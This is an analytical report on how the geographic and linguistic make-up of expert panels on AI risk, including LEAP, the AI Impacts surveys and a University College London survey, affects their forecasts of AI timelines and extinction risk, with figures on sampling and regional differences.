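# Geographic and linguistic representation in AI risk expert panels

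## Expert panels on AI risk and what it means to represent a country or language

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect experts' judgments, often as probabilities or dates. Researchers use it when people have to make decisions before enough evidence is available, as with most questions about advanced AI. A typical survey asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many also ask how probable it is that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Officials and journalists quote the answers as what "AI experts" think.

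Expert panels on AI risk differ in format. Some surveys question each person once. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others between rounds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from its first. In all of these formats, the panel is the people whose answers the study reports.

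Published forecasts can vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports a median date of 2061 from a study published in 2018 and a median of 2047 from a 2023 survey. It also warns of selection bias, which arises when a panel differs from the field it represents. Geography and language are one source of this bias, as many panels consist largely of people who live in rich Western countries and answer in English. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), for instance, 91% of the 54 respondents lived in Europe or North America.

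### How a published figure comes about

LEAP is a convenient example because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly every step of the process. In one of its headline figures, the average expert gives a 23% chance that the world in 2030 will look most like a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. Producing a figure like that takes many steps, and a country's experts can drop out at each one.

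Representation depends first on the target population, the group whose views a panel's results should describe. Murphy and colleagues targeted prominent experts whom policymakers and other leaders would be most inclined to consult. That definition names no country, but who fits it depends on the country, since officials in Washington, Beijing and Nairobi would consult different people. Other studies target AI experts in general, but nobody knows the total population of AI experts, so, as *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) acknowledges, there is no way to determine how well a sample reflects it.

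The organisers next list the people they might invite. This list is the sampling frame, and omissions at this stage are the hardest to correct. LEAP's initial frame held 1,773 people: highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists (including members of a US expert panel), staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at institutions that lead the policy discussion. A machine-learning professor in Hangzhou can enter through citations or conference papers, but a policy scholar who writes in Chinese for a Chinese ministry is much less likely to be included, because that depends on which institutions the organisers regard as leading.

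Smaller surveys depend even more on personal networks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) describes its sampling frame of 92 people as "likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team". For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the author emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

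Invitations can still miss people on the list if they go to an old address, are written in a language the recipient doesn't work in, or come from an organisation the recipient has never heard of. Organisers often ask for recommendations to fill the gaps. LEAP found 172 further invitees this way, and *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) relied on peer recommendations partly to reduce bias. But recommendations may well increase geographic bias, since people tend to recommend people they know.

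Most people invited to take part in expert surveys on AI risk never respond, which biases the results if they differ from those who do. The response rate was 10% in *Why do Experts Disagree*, 25% in *Effective Mitigations*, and 21% in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed authors at two machine-learning conferences. The 2017 survey also compared its 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents, a check few others have made, and found little difference in country of origin. It therefore probably did not lose whole countries through non-response, but the comparison does not cover people who never published at the two conferences.

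In the last step, aggregation, the organisers reduce the answers to a median or a mean. They sometimes weight the answers first, counting some respondents' answers more than others' so that the panel's make-up matches a chosen target. Murphy and colleagues used raking, which adjusts the weights to bring several characteristics into line with their targets. Continent was one of the characteristics, and the weights cut the share of respondents living in North America from 67% to 62%, against a target of 60%. But that target is the make-up of LEAP's own initial frame, so weights of this sort correct for non-response but not for gaps in the frame. They are also coarse, because a weight for Asia lets a respondent in Tokyo stand in for one in Beijing.

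### Where an expert is "from"

A hypothetical researcher, Lin, earned her first degree in Beijing, works for a company in California and answers surveys in English. She is Chinese if classified by region of training (where she did her undergraduate degree), but American if classified by country of work. Her nationality could be either, and it could change through naturalisation without any change in her beliefs about AI. Her working language reveals very little by itself, since many researchers in India and Nigeria also work in English.

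Lin is a made-up example, but such researchers are not unusual. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. Of those then at US institutions, 27% had done their first degree in China and 31% in the United States. The sample included 100 researchers in the United States with first degrees from China, and 87 of them were still in the country six years later. Sheehan and Zhuang call the undergraduate degree a "rough proxy" for country of origin. It is reasonable for that purpose, but it becomes misleading when a survey calls respondents "Chinese" because of their degree and readers assume they are in China.

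Lin may remember how a Chinese laboratory works, but her colleagues are now Californians. She also cannot represent researchers who have never left China to train or work, a group that has grown in recent years. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces researchers on frontier models who never trained, worked or published abroad. A sampling frame of international conference authors will miss researchers who have not published abroad.

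The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, lists its authors' residence and citizenship in separate columns, so a University College London professor appears under both the United Kingdom and Ethiopia. An AI survey could likewise list where each expert trained and works, along with their nationality and language, so that readers could see which of these a claim about "representation" rests on.

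### Four standards of fair representation

Even when the labels are settled, someone has to decide how many places each country should have. The number could depend on the country's share of AI researchers, its share of the people who develop frontier systems, or its share of the people AI affects, or it could be the same for every country.

The latest count of AI researchers by country is in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025 from first degree to current employer. They found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, while 57% had first degrees from China and 13% from the US. In 2022, more worked in the US (46%) than in China (27%), and the gap was wider in Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 sample (59% to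 11%). A panel that mirrored the field in 2019 and kept the same make-up would now be about 30 percentage points short on researchers in China.

The exact shares deserve some caution. The career histories come from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. The 60% of authors whom the study did not trace may also differ from the rest. A separate analysis by The Economist found that 51% of authors started out in China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Both analyses found that China trained the most authors by a wide margin.

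Outside a single conference, the answer depends on who counts as a researcher. 凤凰网 also cites figures from the data firm Digital Science, which counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States, roughly sixteen times Digital Science's US figure, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The ranking omits China because its data cover only talent outside China, so the report's claim that the US has more AI talent than any other country can't settle the comparison with China.

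Nobody publishes a good head count of frontier developers by country, so models have to serve as a proxy. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models for 2025, including 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. "Notable" is looser than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being highly cited, and a model with authors in two countries counts for both. A model's country also doesn't show where its contributors studied. According to an Economist analysis reported by 凤凰网, 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one Chinese degree.

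If a panel is meant to represent the people affected by a risk, each country's weight on the question of extinction should match its share of the world's population, because extinction would affect everyone alive. The weights would be quite different for narrower harms, such as lost call-centre jobs. Under equal seats, each of the 193 members of the United Nations gets about half a percent of the panel, regardless of its population or any other count.

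| Standard | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers by country of work (NeurIPS 2025) | 41% | 34% |
| Researchers by region of training (NeurIPS 2025) | 57% | 13% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 of 95 | 50 of 95 |
| World population, approximate | 17% | 4% |
| Equal seats for UN members | 0.5% | 0.5% |

China's fair share of a panel thus runs from half a percent to 57%, depending on the measure, and calling a panel "unrepresentative" means little until the critic says which measure they are using. That choice should depend mostly on what the panel's results are for. A survey presented in its title as the opinion of AI researchers should be judged by each country's share of researchers. Giving every country equal seats makes sense for a body that advises governments, but little sense for one that forecasts benchmark scores.

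### When a missing group biases the number

A lopsided panel does not have to give a wrong answer. Two things must hold together: the panel under-represents (or over-represents) a group, and the group's members would answer differently from everyone else. For a mean, the relation is exact:

bias in the mean = (panel share − target share) × (group mean − mean of the rest)

Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the panel and *t* of the target population, and its members answer *g* on average while the rest answer *r*. The panel's mean is *pg* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and the target population's mean is *tg* + (1 − *t*)*r*. The bias is the difference between them, (*p* − *t*)(*g* − *r*), which is zero if the group's share of the panel matches its share of the population or if its average answer matches everyone else's. If the group's share of the panel were 30 percentage points too low and its average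 answer differed by 10 points, the published probability would shift by 3 points.

LEAP includes a test of whether over-representing one group changes a panel's results, though the group is not geographic. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with directing resources to do the most good, and the organisers counted anyone working on AI safety or existential risk as affiliated with it. Affiliates were 14% of the people invited and 28% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues reduced the affiliates' weight to correct for this, the aggregate results did not change meaningfully. The affiliates evidently did not answer very differently on these questions, many of which concerned topics such as electricity use and working hours. Reweighting might matter more on the extinction question.

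If a panel has no members from a group, its data cannot show how that group would have answered, and weighting cannot help because there are no answers to weight. The formula does not apply to medians, which most surveys publish. How far a median shifts depends on how many answers lie near the middle. The formula also assumes that panelists from a group answer as the rest of that group would. If all the "Chinese" panelists are people like Lin, the panel can meet its target share and still misreport what researchers in China think.

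### The case for wider panels, and the reply

The formula supports the accuracy argument for broader representation only if researchers in different places give different answers. If researchers in Beijing and Berkeley give the same probabilities, adding more from Beijing raises recruitment costs without changing the panel's estimate.

The argument from local knowledge depends more on what panelists know than on how many of them there are. Someone at a Chinese developer knows more about how that company tests its models than a think-tank analyst in Washington does, and a Kenyan health official can better judge whether Kenyan clinics will adopt a diagnostic system. A few such people can improve a forecast if panelists share their reasons as well as their numbers. In a one-off survey that reports a median, their knowledge has little effect on the result.

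The argument from legitimacy is different because it holds even if everyone agrees. People who bear a risk have some claim to a say in how others describe it. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about public surveys. They reviewed 44 papers and found that 11 had no author from the country under study and 38 had taken no feedback from participants at the design stage. They conclude that Western assumptions can enter through the questions. Expert surveys are open to the same objection, and adding panel members would not resolve it if the same few institutions still wrote the questionnaire.

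The usual reply is that panels should recruit where the relevant expertise is, which is where companies build frontier systems. This argument has considerable merit. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95. Leading developers no longer disclose training code or dataset sizes for several of their largest models, so an outsider in Lagos or Lyon has to forecast from what they choose to publish.

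The reply is weaker than it looks as a defence of existing panels, though. One of those three companies is Chinese, and the United Kingdom, home to many of the policy institutes that panels draw on, has a single model in the national tally. Existing panels also do not consist mainly of frontier developers. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of LEAP's invitees and 8% of its respondents. Murphy and colleagues also found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, so working close to the frontier has not visibly changed the answers so far, at least among the few insiders who took part. The reply also applies to only some of the questions panels ask. Knowing how to train a large model helps much more in predicting what the next model will do than in predicting how Indonesia's government will respond to it.

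## Where the panelists live and work

In one recent survey, a quarter of the experts were based in the United States; in another, all of them were. Much of the difference comes from how the organisers recruited people. Some started with prominent people and institutions, some used lists of published authors, and some asked for volunteers.

### Starting from prominent people and institutions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had 339 experts when its first results came out in November 2025. Its target make-up was 60% North American, 23% European, 14% Asian and 3% from other regions, according to an appendix by Murphy and colleagues. The target matches the regional mix of the organisers' initial list of experts, so it depends entirely on where they found those names.

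The US Economic Experts Panel, a standing group of prominent economists at American universities, supplied 60 names. Most of the other economists came from a search for highly cited work on AI, technological change and growth. That search reached beyond the United States, and the most common employers it found included the OECD in Paris, the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and the US Census Bureau.

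For computer science, the organisers took the 200 most-cited AI authors since 2012 and another 100 earlier-career authors. Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon were among the institutions with the most people on this citation list. Citation totals favour researchers whose main work is several years old, when China's share of the field was much smaller, so the citation list probably reflects the field's earlier geography. The organisers also invited first authors from top-reviewed papers at the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, with more from recent years. These authors made up roughly a third of the computer scientists on the initial list and are probably LEAP's best route to younger researchers in China.

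Chinese companies appear on the industry list. Murphy and colleagues ranked AI developers separately by the computing power used to train their models and by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Alibaba and DeepSeek were near the top of the combined list. But the organisers aimed for ten people from each of the top five developers in a ranking and only six from each of the next ten. In the paper, the top five by computing power are xAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, all American-owned. A larger group of industry invitees worked for AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, and the organisers could invite only people whose contact details they found in Crunchbase, a commercial database.

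The policy group leans heavily towards Washington. The organisers merged two published lists of think tanks and picked up to five researchers at random from each of 62 organisations or programmes. Of the 119 policy experts who took part, 75 work for 17 organisations that the paper names. Fifteen of these have their headquarters in the United States, one in Britain and one in Canada.

Differences in people's willingness to take part probably added to the geographic imbalance. The organisers' list eventually grew to about 4,000 people. About 11% of those listed under policy completed at least one survey, compared with 3.5% of those listed under industry, which included the staff of Chinese developers. Some of the later searches for participants also focused on the United States. To find more economists, for example, the organisers went through the speakers and attendees of conferences on the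 economics of AI, but only those held in the United States or online. They also asked each invitee to recommend two people who would probably agree with them and two who would probably disagree. This may widen the range of opinion without widening the range of countries, because an American invitee could easily recommend four other Americans.

The target does not account for the additions or the referrals, which may be one reason North Americans made up more of the first wave (67%) than of the target. The paper gives no figure for China. It reports only the North American share of respondents, so the other 33% could be mostly Europeans.

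These percentages also date from the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and 23% fewer experts completed the second. By the eighth wave, in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 264 people who had answered both that survey and the first, including superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Its posts on the eighth and ninth waves do not include an updated breakdown by continent.

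A mostly North American panel suits many of LEAP's early questions, which were about American work hours, electricity use and ride-hailing trips, but it is harder to defend for some of the newer ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. A catastrophe means more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. Another question in that wave was when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union qualified as major governments, so a Chinese restriction would not have counted.

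### Starting from published papers

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London used a much broader list. It contained the 165,226 people who wrote 43,325 AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The team emailed a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, so everyone on the list had the same 60% chance of selection, regardless of location, seniority or number of papers.

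The team received usable answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The higher response rate it reports, 7.6%, matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire.

The respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom, 8% in China and 29% in the European Union. Europe was therefore the largest region, with at least 40%. British researchers may have been more likely to respond to an email from a London university, although the paper does not give the number of British invitees.

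Only 3,765 of the 4,260 respondents named a country, so the percentages depend on which total is used. O'Donovan and colleagues count 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries, a group in which they include China. They report this as 17%, which is the share of all respondents. Among those who named a country, it is 19%. They do not say which total they used for the national percentages. If those are also shares of all respondents, the United States had 28% of those who named a country and China had 9%.

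Even if all 495 people who named no country worked in China, its share would be about a fifth, so blank answers cannot explain why it is so low. The Carnegie Endowment counted NeurIPS authors and found that 27% worked in China in 2022 and 41% in 2025. The comparison is rough because NeurIPS is much more selective than a preprint site, but the gap is large.

Researchers in China may have been scarce among the authors on the list, or they may have been less likely to reply to an English-only survey from a foreign university. Without a count of invitees by country, it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed. Low response seems more likely, since anyone who had posted an AI paper on the site was eligible, and Chinese researchers post many. Language may not have been the main obstacle, because everyone on the list had written or co-written a paper in English.

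About 60% of the 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries worked in China or India. The remaining 286 or so, 8% of all respondents who named a country, were spread across 45 other countries, an average of about six per country. None of these 45 countries is likely to have enough respondents for a separate estimate, but together they have more respondents than many expert panels have members.

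The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. The survey's headline finding is that only 3.4% of the answers fell into the existential risk category, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

The 3.4% is the share of respondents who named existential risk as their biggest worry, not a probability of extinction. A respondent who thinks extinction fairly likely but worries more about unemployment would not count towards it. The figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) each had a separate category. Adding these three to existential risk would give at most 10.4%, and probably less because some answers fell into more than one category.

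O'Donovan and colleagues compared men with women, universities with companies, and people who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable with those who don't, but they do not break these worries down by country. The only geographic check they describe was on researchers in the UK, whom they wanted to compare with the British public, and it showed no substantial differences on any major issue. The 3.4% figure therefore doesn't show whether researchers in China or Brazil worry less about extinction than researchers in California. A full breakdown would have helped only a little, because the survey had roughly 300 respondents in China. A rate of 3.4% there would mean about ten people, so only a large difference from other countries could be distinguished from chance.

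### Asking for volunteers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 drew many of its experts from a small community. Its organisers contacted groups that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised through blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers chose 80 experts after reviewing their backgrounds. Of these, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on long-run risks in general.

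The tournament's report does not say where these experts lived. It gives their fields and how many of them had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year (44%). About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Since the movement's main centres are in California and southern England, the experts were probably mostly American and British, but the published description is not enough to confirm it.

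This omission also limits what anyone can learn from the tournament's track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Comparing countries in the same way would require knowing where the participants lived, and with 80 experts, most countries would have had few or none.

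The introduction to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) still cites the tournament's estimate of roughly a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. The paper reports a Delphi study that the researchers ran in late 2025 with 272 experts. They recruited through referrals, professional networks, a public self-nomination form, and a database of conference attendees and published authors. The database and referrals produced 163 participants from 826 invitations, so the other 109, or 40% of the panel, must have come through the networks and the form.

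To qualify, volunteers needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This rule doesn't favour any country, and a policy paper in Chinese or Portuguese could presumably count, but only people who had heard of the study could volunteer. Saeri and colleagues also warn that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts.

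The panel covered 37 countries, but most of the 211 experts who gave a region were from North America (43%) or Europe (36%). Only 8% were from Asia, about 17 people, and 1% from Africa, two or three people. The numbers are smaller for individual risks because the experts rated only those they knew about. One of the 24 risks had 34 raters, and if 8% of them came from Asia, that would be about three people.

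The number of countries a survey covers is generally a poor guide to its geographic balance. One respondent is enough to add a country, so the number tends to rise with the size of the survey. The University College London survey covered 92 countries, but about two-thirds of its respondents were in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union.

### How the invitation list decides who is scarce

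Some surveys deliberately cover only one country. *Appendix A* (Gottfried, Anderson and Pasquini, 2025) of the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes a sample of 1,013 AI experts, all living in the United States. This is sensible for a study that compares experts with the American public, because both groups live under the same laws and in the same labour market. But others could misapply the results, because the report's title doesn't specify where the experts live and a reader could easily take them to be from anywhere.

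| Panel | Experts | Where the names came from | North America | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 | Existential-risk organisations, universities, laboratories, blogs, Twitter | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| University College London survey, 2024 | 4,260 | Random draw from authors of AI preprints | US 25% | EU 29%, UK 11% | China 8% |
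| Pew expert survey, published 2025 | 1,013 | Experts living in the US | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LEAP, 2025 | 339 | Citations, conferences, AI companies, think tanks, referrals | 67% of first wave (target 60%) | Target 23% | Target 14% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 | Database, referrals, networks, self-nomination | 43% | 36% | 8% |

The columns are not fully comparable because the University College London survey reports countries instead of continents, and LEAP's figures for Europe and Asia are targets. The choice of list still seems to affect the geographic mix more than who replies. In LEAP, the North American share rose by seven percentage points between the initial list and the first-wave respondents, and some of that rise may have come from the later additions. The gap between LEAP's initial list and the University College London respondents is about 35 points, though it would be smaller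 if the London figure included Canada and Mexico, and who replied to the London survey may also explain some of it.

Europeans are scarce mainly on panels that recruit from frontier companies and American think tanks. Europe has many researchers who publish papers but few companies that train the largest models, so its share is 23% in LEAP's target and at least 40% in the survey of preprint authors. Organisers who want more Europeans could give more places to published researchers.

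Getting more experts from China is harder. In all four panels that report any geography, the share of panelists from China is far below China's share of NeurIPS authors, and the remedy differs by panel. LEAP's organisers could add Chinese policy institutes and universities to their list, or give Alibaba and DeepSeek as many places as OpenAI. The University College London team's list was already open to Chinese authors, so the team might have gained more from a partner university in China and a translated questionnaire. Organisers could also recruit from lists of authors at leading AI conferences, as the AI Impacts surveys do, but these lists reach technical researchers in China and few of the people who advise its government.

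Head counts by residence also don't show which experts have moved, as the hypothetical Lin did. LEAP classifies experts by where they live, and the University College London survey classifies them mostly by where they work, so both would count Lin as American. Neither publishes the regions where its respondents trained.

Experts in the rest of the Global South are scarce on every list, especially those that select for prominence. Africa, Latin America and Oceania together make up 3% of LEAP's target, which would be about ten people in a panel of 339, some of whom may well be Australian. Several of LEAP's entry routes depend on citations or on an employer's funding. Even candidates referred by a colleague had to fit one of the panel's other categories or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for PhD students and postgraduate researchers).

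The University College London survey shows that there are experts in low- and middle-income countries other than China and India, and that some will answer without payment. About 286 did so, whereas LEAP pays its experts about $167 per survey. But the London team set a low standard for expertise, requiring only one co-authored paper and including people who merely apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. That standard is reasonable for a survey about researchers' worries. A higher one is easier to justify for LEAP's forecasts of what the most capable systems will do, although citation counts are a crude way to set it.

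## How answers differ by region within the same survey

A shortage of Asian experts biases a forecast only if the missing experts would have answered differently, which a head count can't show. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that sent nearly the same questionnaire to authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In each survey, respondents used the same definitions, answered at about the same time and received randomly assigned question wordings. A gap between regions therefore probably reflects differences between the respondents, although an English questionnaire may still affect people's answers differently depending on their first language.

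AI Impacts groups respondents by the region where they trained, so a researcher who took her first degree in Beijing would be in its Asian group. That group includes both people who live in Asia and people who left years ago.

### Thirty years or seventy-four

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied, and 259 answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within each of three fixed periods. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%.

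The average curve crossed 50% after 30 years (2046) for respondents trained in Asia and after 74 years (2090) for those trained in North America. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Because China's figure is so close to Asia's, respondents trained elsewhere in Asia probably gave similar answers, unless nearly all of the Asian group had trained in China.

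These dates depend partly on the method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both involve judgement. Averaging the curves can also make the crossing point much later if a minority think HLMI is centuries away.

A regression in the 2016 paper avoids some of this. It estimates how the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's own 50% date varies with region, holding constant gender, citations, years since starting a PhD and the format of the question. Raising *e* to the power of a region's coefficient gives a multiplier relative to Asia, the baseline. North America's coefficient is 1.05, so people trained there typically gave about 2.9 times as many years as similar people trained in Asia. Europe's coefficient is 0.52, or about 1.7 times as many years. If someone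 trained in Asia says 20 years, a similar person trained in Europe would say about 34 and one trained in North America about 57.

The multipliers are imprecise. Based on the standard errors, the North American multiplier could plausibly be between 1.9 and 4.3, and the European one between 1.1 and 2.6. Both ranges exclude 1, the value that would mean no difference from Asia.

The regression also includes a coefficient for the Middle East, which is slightly negative (−0.23). People trained there gave about 20% fewer years than those trained in Asia, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. The paper presents its result as Asians expecting HLMI 44 years before North Americans, but North America looks at least as much like the outlier as Asia does.

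Another group of respondents answered questions about specific jobs and about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the number of years from 2016 until the predicted chance of automation reaches 50%.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
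| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

Forecasts from Asia and North America differ by about five months for truck drivers. Companies were already testing self-driving vehicles on public roads in 2016, so researchers everywhere had much the same evidence. The gap between the two regions is proportionally widest for shop assistants. Europeans gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons and the earliest for AI researchers.

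Small samples may explain some of this unevenness. Only 97 people answered the question on full automation, perhaps 30 of them trained in Asia and 25 in North America. If the job questions went to the same people, as they did in later years, a few unusual answers could move any of these figures by years.

### A smaller gap in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys together. In both years, as in 2016, respondents trained in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those trained in North America. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the original two conferences. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those it reached.

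The 2023 survey is large enough to compare regions. Among those who answered the HLMI question and whose region is known, 624 (39%) had trained in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 in other regions. Asia's share is far higher than in LEAP or the Delphi study on AI risks, although those two count people by where they live. The 72 people from other regions are too few and too mixed to represent Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

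In 2023, respondents trained in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. This gap isn't directly comparable to the 44-year gap in 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone. The 2023 comparison group also included Europeans, whose forecasts were closer to Asia's in 2016 and who outnumbered North Americans in 2023.

Everyone's timelines had also shortened, which shrinks any gap measured in years. The whole 2023 sample gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years away. If the two groups average out to that figure, they expected HLMI in very roughly 17 and 28 years, a ratio of about 1.6. Applying the 2016 multipliers to the 2023 mix of respondents gives a ratio of about 2. By this ratio, the disagreement has probably narrowed only modestly since 2016.

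The overall forecast in the 2023 survey (2047) is also almost identical to the one Asian-trained respondents gave in 2016 (2046). The rest of the field had moved towards them. This counts against treating their 2016 answers as an oddity, though it doesn't prove they were right, because both dates are still two decades away.

Shorter-term predictions would be a better test of who forecasts well. The 2023 survey collected around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to fine-tuning a language model. Nearly 100 of the estimates for each task would have come from people trained in Asia, enough for a useful comparison as the predicted dates arrive. Grace and colleagues don't break these estimates down by region.

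AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they do not appear to have been published since. The 2023 figures are therefore the latest regional results from this series.

### More extinction risk, and more hope

On the extinction question, the median answer in 2023 was 10% among people trained in Asia and 5% among those trained in Europe or North America.

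That doubling may reflect only a small difference in opinion. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a group's median can jump from 5% to 10% once just over half of its members answer 10% or more. In the whole sample, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on which of three versions of the question they saw. A shift of a few percentage points in that share can double the median. Regional means would be more informative, but Grace and colleagues give only medians by region.

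Answers probably vary far more within a region than between regions. The 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the most widely asked version of the question, several times the gap between the regional medians.

Another question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These are the median answers, which need not add up to 100%:

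| Outcome | Asia | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On this question, respondents trained in Asia seem more optimistic. They gave more weight to both good outcomes and less to "on balance bad". Respondents in every regional group gave the worst outcome 5%, so the Asian group's extra pessimism appears only when respondents are asked directly about extinction.

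The wording may explain some of this. The extinction question also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and a respondent could expect humans to lose control of their future without calling the result extremely bad. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Dividing 100% among five outcomes also leaves less probability for each. The 10% does not show that researchers trained in Asia are more worried about AI in general.

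The regional figures help answer a common complaint about these surveys, that people already worried about AI were more likely to reply. Grace argues that if people replied because they recognised AI Impacts or its partners, the effect should be stronger in some groups, such as those with first degrees from the United States. But the median was at least 5% in every group she checked. The highest median came from Asia, where AI Impacts, a small Californian research group, is presumably less well known, which strengthens her argument.

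### Who did not answer

In the 2016 survey, people trained in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share trained in North America was higher among respondents (25.4%) than among non-respondents (22.1%).

These percentages include people whose first degree the organisers couldn't trace, and there were more of them among non-respondents. Without them, Asia's share is about 39% of non-respondents and 33% of respondents. Chance could still explain this gap, but the result is less reassuring than the published one.

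For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that "people in Asia" were 84% as likely as average to respond. Grace's FAQ describes this group as people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, although the phrase suggests people who live there. Women, people working in industry and authors with at least 1,000 citations were all less likely to respond than this group.

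AI Impacts infers that a survey without this bias would show AI arriving sooner and carrying more risk. That direction is right if the Asian-trained researchers who did not respond think like those who did. The correction would be small, moving the overall date by roughly a year. The University College London survey reports no comparable check, so this kind of error is harder to rule out in its results.

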